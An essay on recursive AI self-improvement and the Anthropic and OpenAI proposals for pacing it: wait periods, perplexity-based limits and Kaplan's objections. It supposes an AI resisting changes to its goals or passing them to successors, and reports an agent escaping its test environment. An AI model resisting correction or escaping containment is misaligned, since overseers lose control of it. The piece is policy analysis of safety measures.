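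Competition weakens the argument too. If another company is about to build a more capable system, an AI doesn't avoid the danger by refusing to build a successor. It might prefer a successor that shares most of its goals to a rival's system that shares none.

Even if Salib is right, his argument is only partly reassuring. An AI that refused to build a successor to protect its goals might also resist when people tried to change those goals. Once it learned how to pass its goals on, it would have a reason to build one, and those goals might not be the ones people wanted. In the best case, which Anthropic mentions, models are wise enough to stop development themselves if nobody has found a way to make it safe.

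### Doubts about the danger

Many critics think the AI companies exaggerate. After Anthropic warned in June 2026 that recursive self-improvement could arrive soon, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, didn't see much cause for concern. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, he said the growing share of code that AI writes shows that the technology is helpful, not that it has made "a great leap", and that progress might or might not speed up. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote that the big AI companies were all joining the "hype train" of recursive self-improvement.

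There are good reasons to be suspicious of Anthropic's warning that its product may soon be able to build its own successor. The warning also advertises the product, and Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public only days before. Giansiracusa was right that lines of code are weak evidence that progress has sped up. METR's later assessment of Anthropic is better evidence, though it doesn't show that AI systems will soon improve themselves without human help.

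Slower progress would reduce the danger by giving people more time to check each generation, but models could still pass on flaws. A stronger reason for optimism is that tools for checking AI may improve along with AI. If each generation finds faults in its successors more reliably than the last one did, the risk per generation could fall, though nobody has measured whether it is falling or rising. If the risk were 1% for the first generation and halved with each one after that, the total risk would stay below 2% however many generations followed.

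Giansiracusa also said there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, and doubted that Anthropic really wanted one. He was too confident about individual companies. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from its test environment. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January to work on security and alignment. But these delays are short and each company chose its own, so he may still be right that rivals won't agree to slow down together.

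### Anthropic's proposals for a slowdown

In its June essay, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI. The company expected to take part if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. It thought that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change which company was ahead.

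A coordinated pause is much harder. Leading developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to confirm that the others had. Anthropic pointed out that a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, that the equipment has many other uses, and that a company that secretly continued could take the lead. The agreement would also have to specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Countries have solved similar problems before, as in the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but they took decades to build the necessary methods and trust.

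Anthropic's chief executive had earlier wanted the option of a slowdown, but by September he wanted developers to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that they must improve their models' abilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November he set out principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five, including outside evaluators who have the same access as employees and a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

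Under the proposed speed limit, a company whose new model advances the frontier would have to wait before using it for AI research. The legally required wait would be 60 to 90 days, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026). Anthropic is already trying a voluntary 14-day wait for research that would make AI more capable.

A waiting period sets a maximum number of generations per year, even if AI learns to do everything else instantly. A company could fit in 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait. Twenty generations, the number in the earlier calculation, would take at least 280 days with the shorter wait and almost five years with the longer one. The wait wouldn't make any single generation safer unless people used the time to check it, and it wouldn't limit how much a model could improve in one step.

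### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI has proposed limiting how capable AI becomes instead of how often companies can use it to build the next system. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggested that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that no developer would cross until people had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to today's practice of monitoring the reasoning that models write down.

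An advantage of this kind of limit for recursive self-improvement is that it applies to the finished model, however much of the work AI did. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki giving a reason for urgency as well. He expected models to gain further transformative abilities once their loss (the logarithm of perplexity) fell to about 0.68–0.70. He didn't know what those abilities would be, and he expected current methods of checking models to get worse at the same time.

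A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the company supported the idea. They proposed that limits on how far AI may exceed people should loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a company should have to show that its safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that their concerns went beyond the usual worry about inherited flaws. They thought people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was vastly beyond human understanding.

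The proposal leaves out most of what would make it enforceable. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if a company broke it. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is a little harsh, since a commitment to stop at an agreed threshold would be a real limit, though there is no such threshold so far.

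### Kaplan's objections to perplexity

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and agreed on the purpose, writing that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". But he thought pretraining loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The main one is that it misses what models learn afterwards. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures that Kaplan used, which combine OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's own index of abilities:

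| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan concluded that a low loss is a sign of a capable model, but that a higher loss doesn't rule one out.

Kaplan also argued that companies could easily evade a limit on loss. They could change their training in ways that made the loss look worse without weakening the finished model. If the limit covered only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. The faulty practice environments at his own company are an example of how reinforcement learning can cause misalignment.

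Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 100-word text equally well, each with a total loss of 150. If one splits the text into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 1.5 and 1.0. Anthropic would therefore reach a limit on loss per token sooner, which gives it a commercial reason to object. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this distortion, but the companies would also have to use the same text and keep it out of their training data.

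These objections are strong against a limit based on perplexity alone, but Pachocki had asked for other measurements too. The two companies are closer than their exchange suggests. Kaplan would keep tracking loss, but would also track what the finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic has also proposed publishing how well people oversee AI agents inside the company. Kaplan wants outside auditors to work within AI companies and verify such figures, because the models that matter most for self-improvement may be ones that nobody outside has used.
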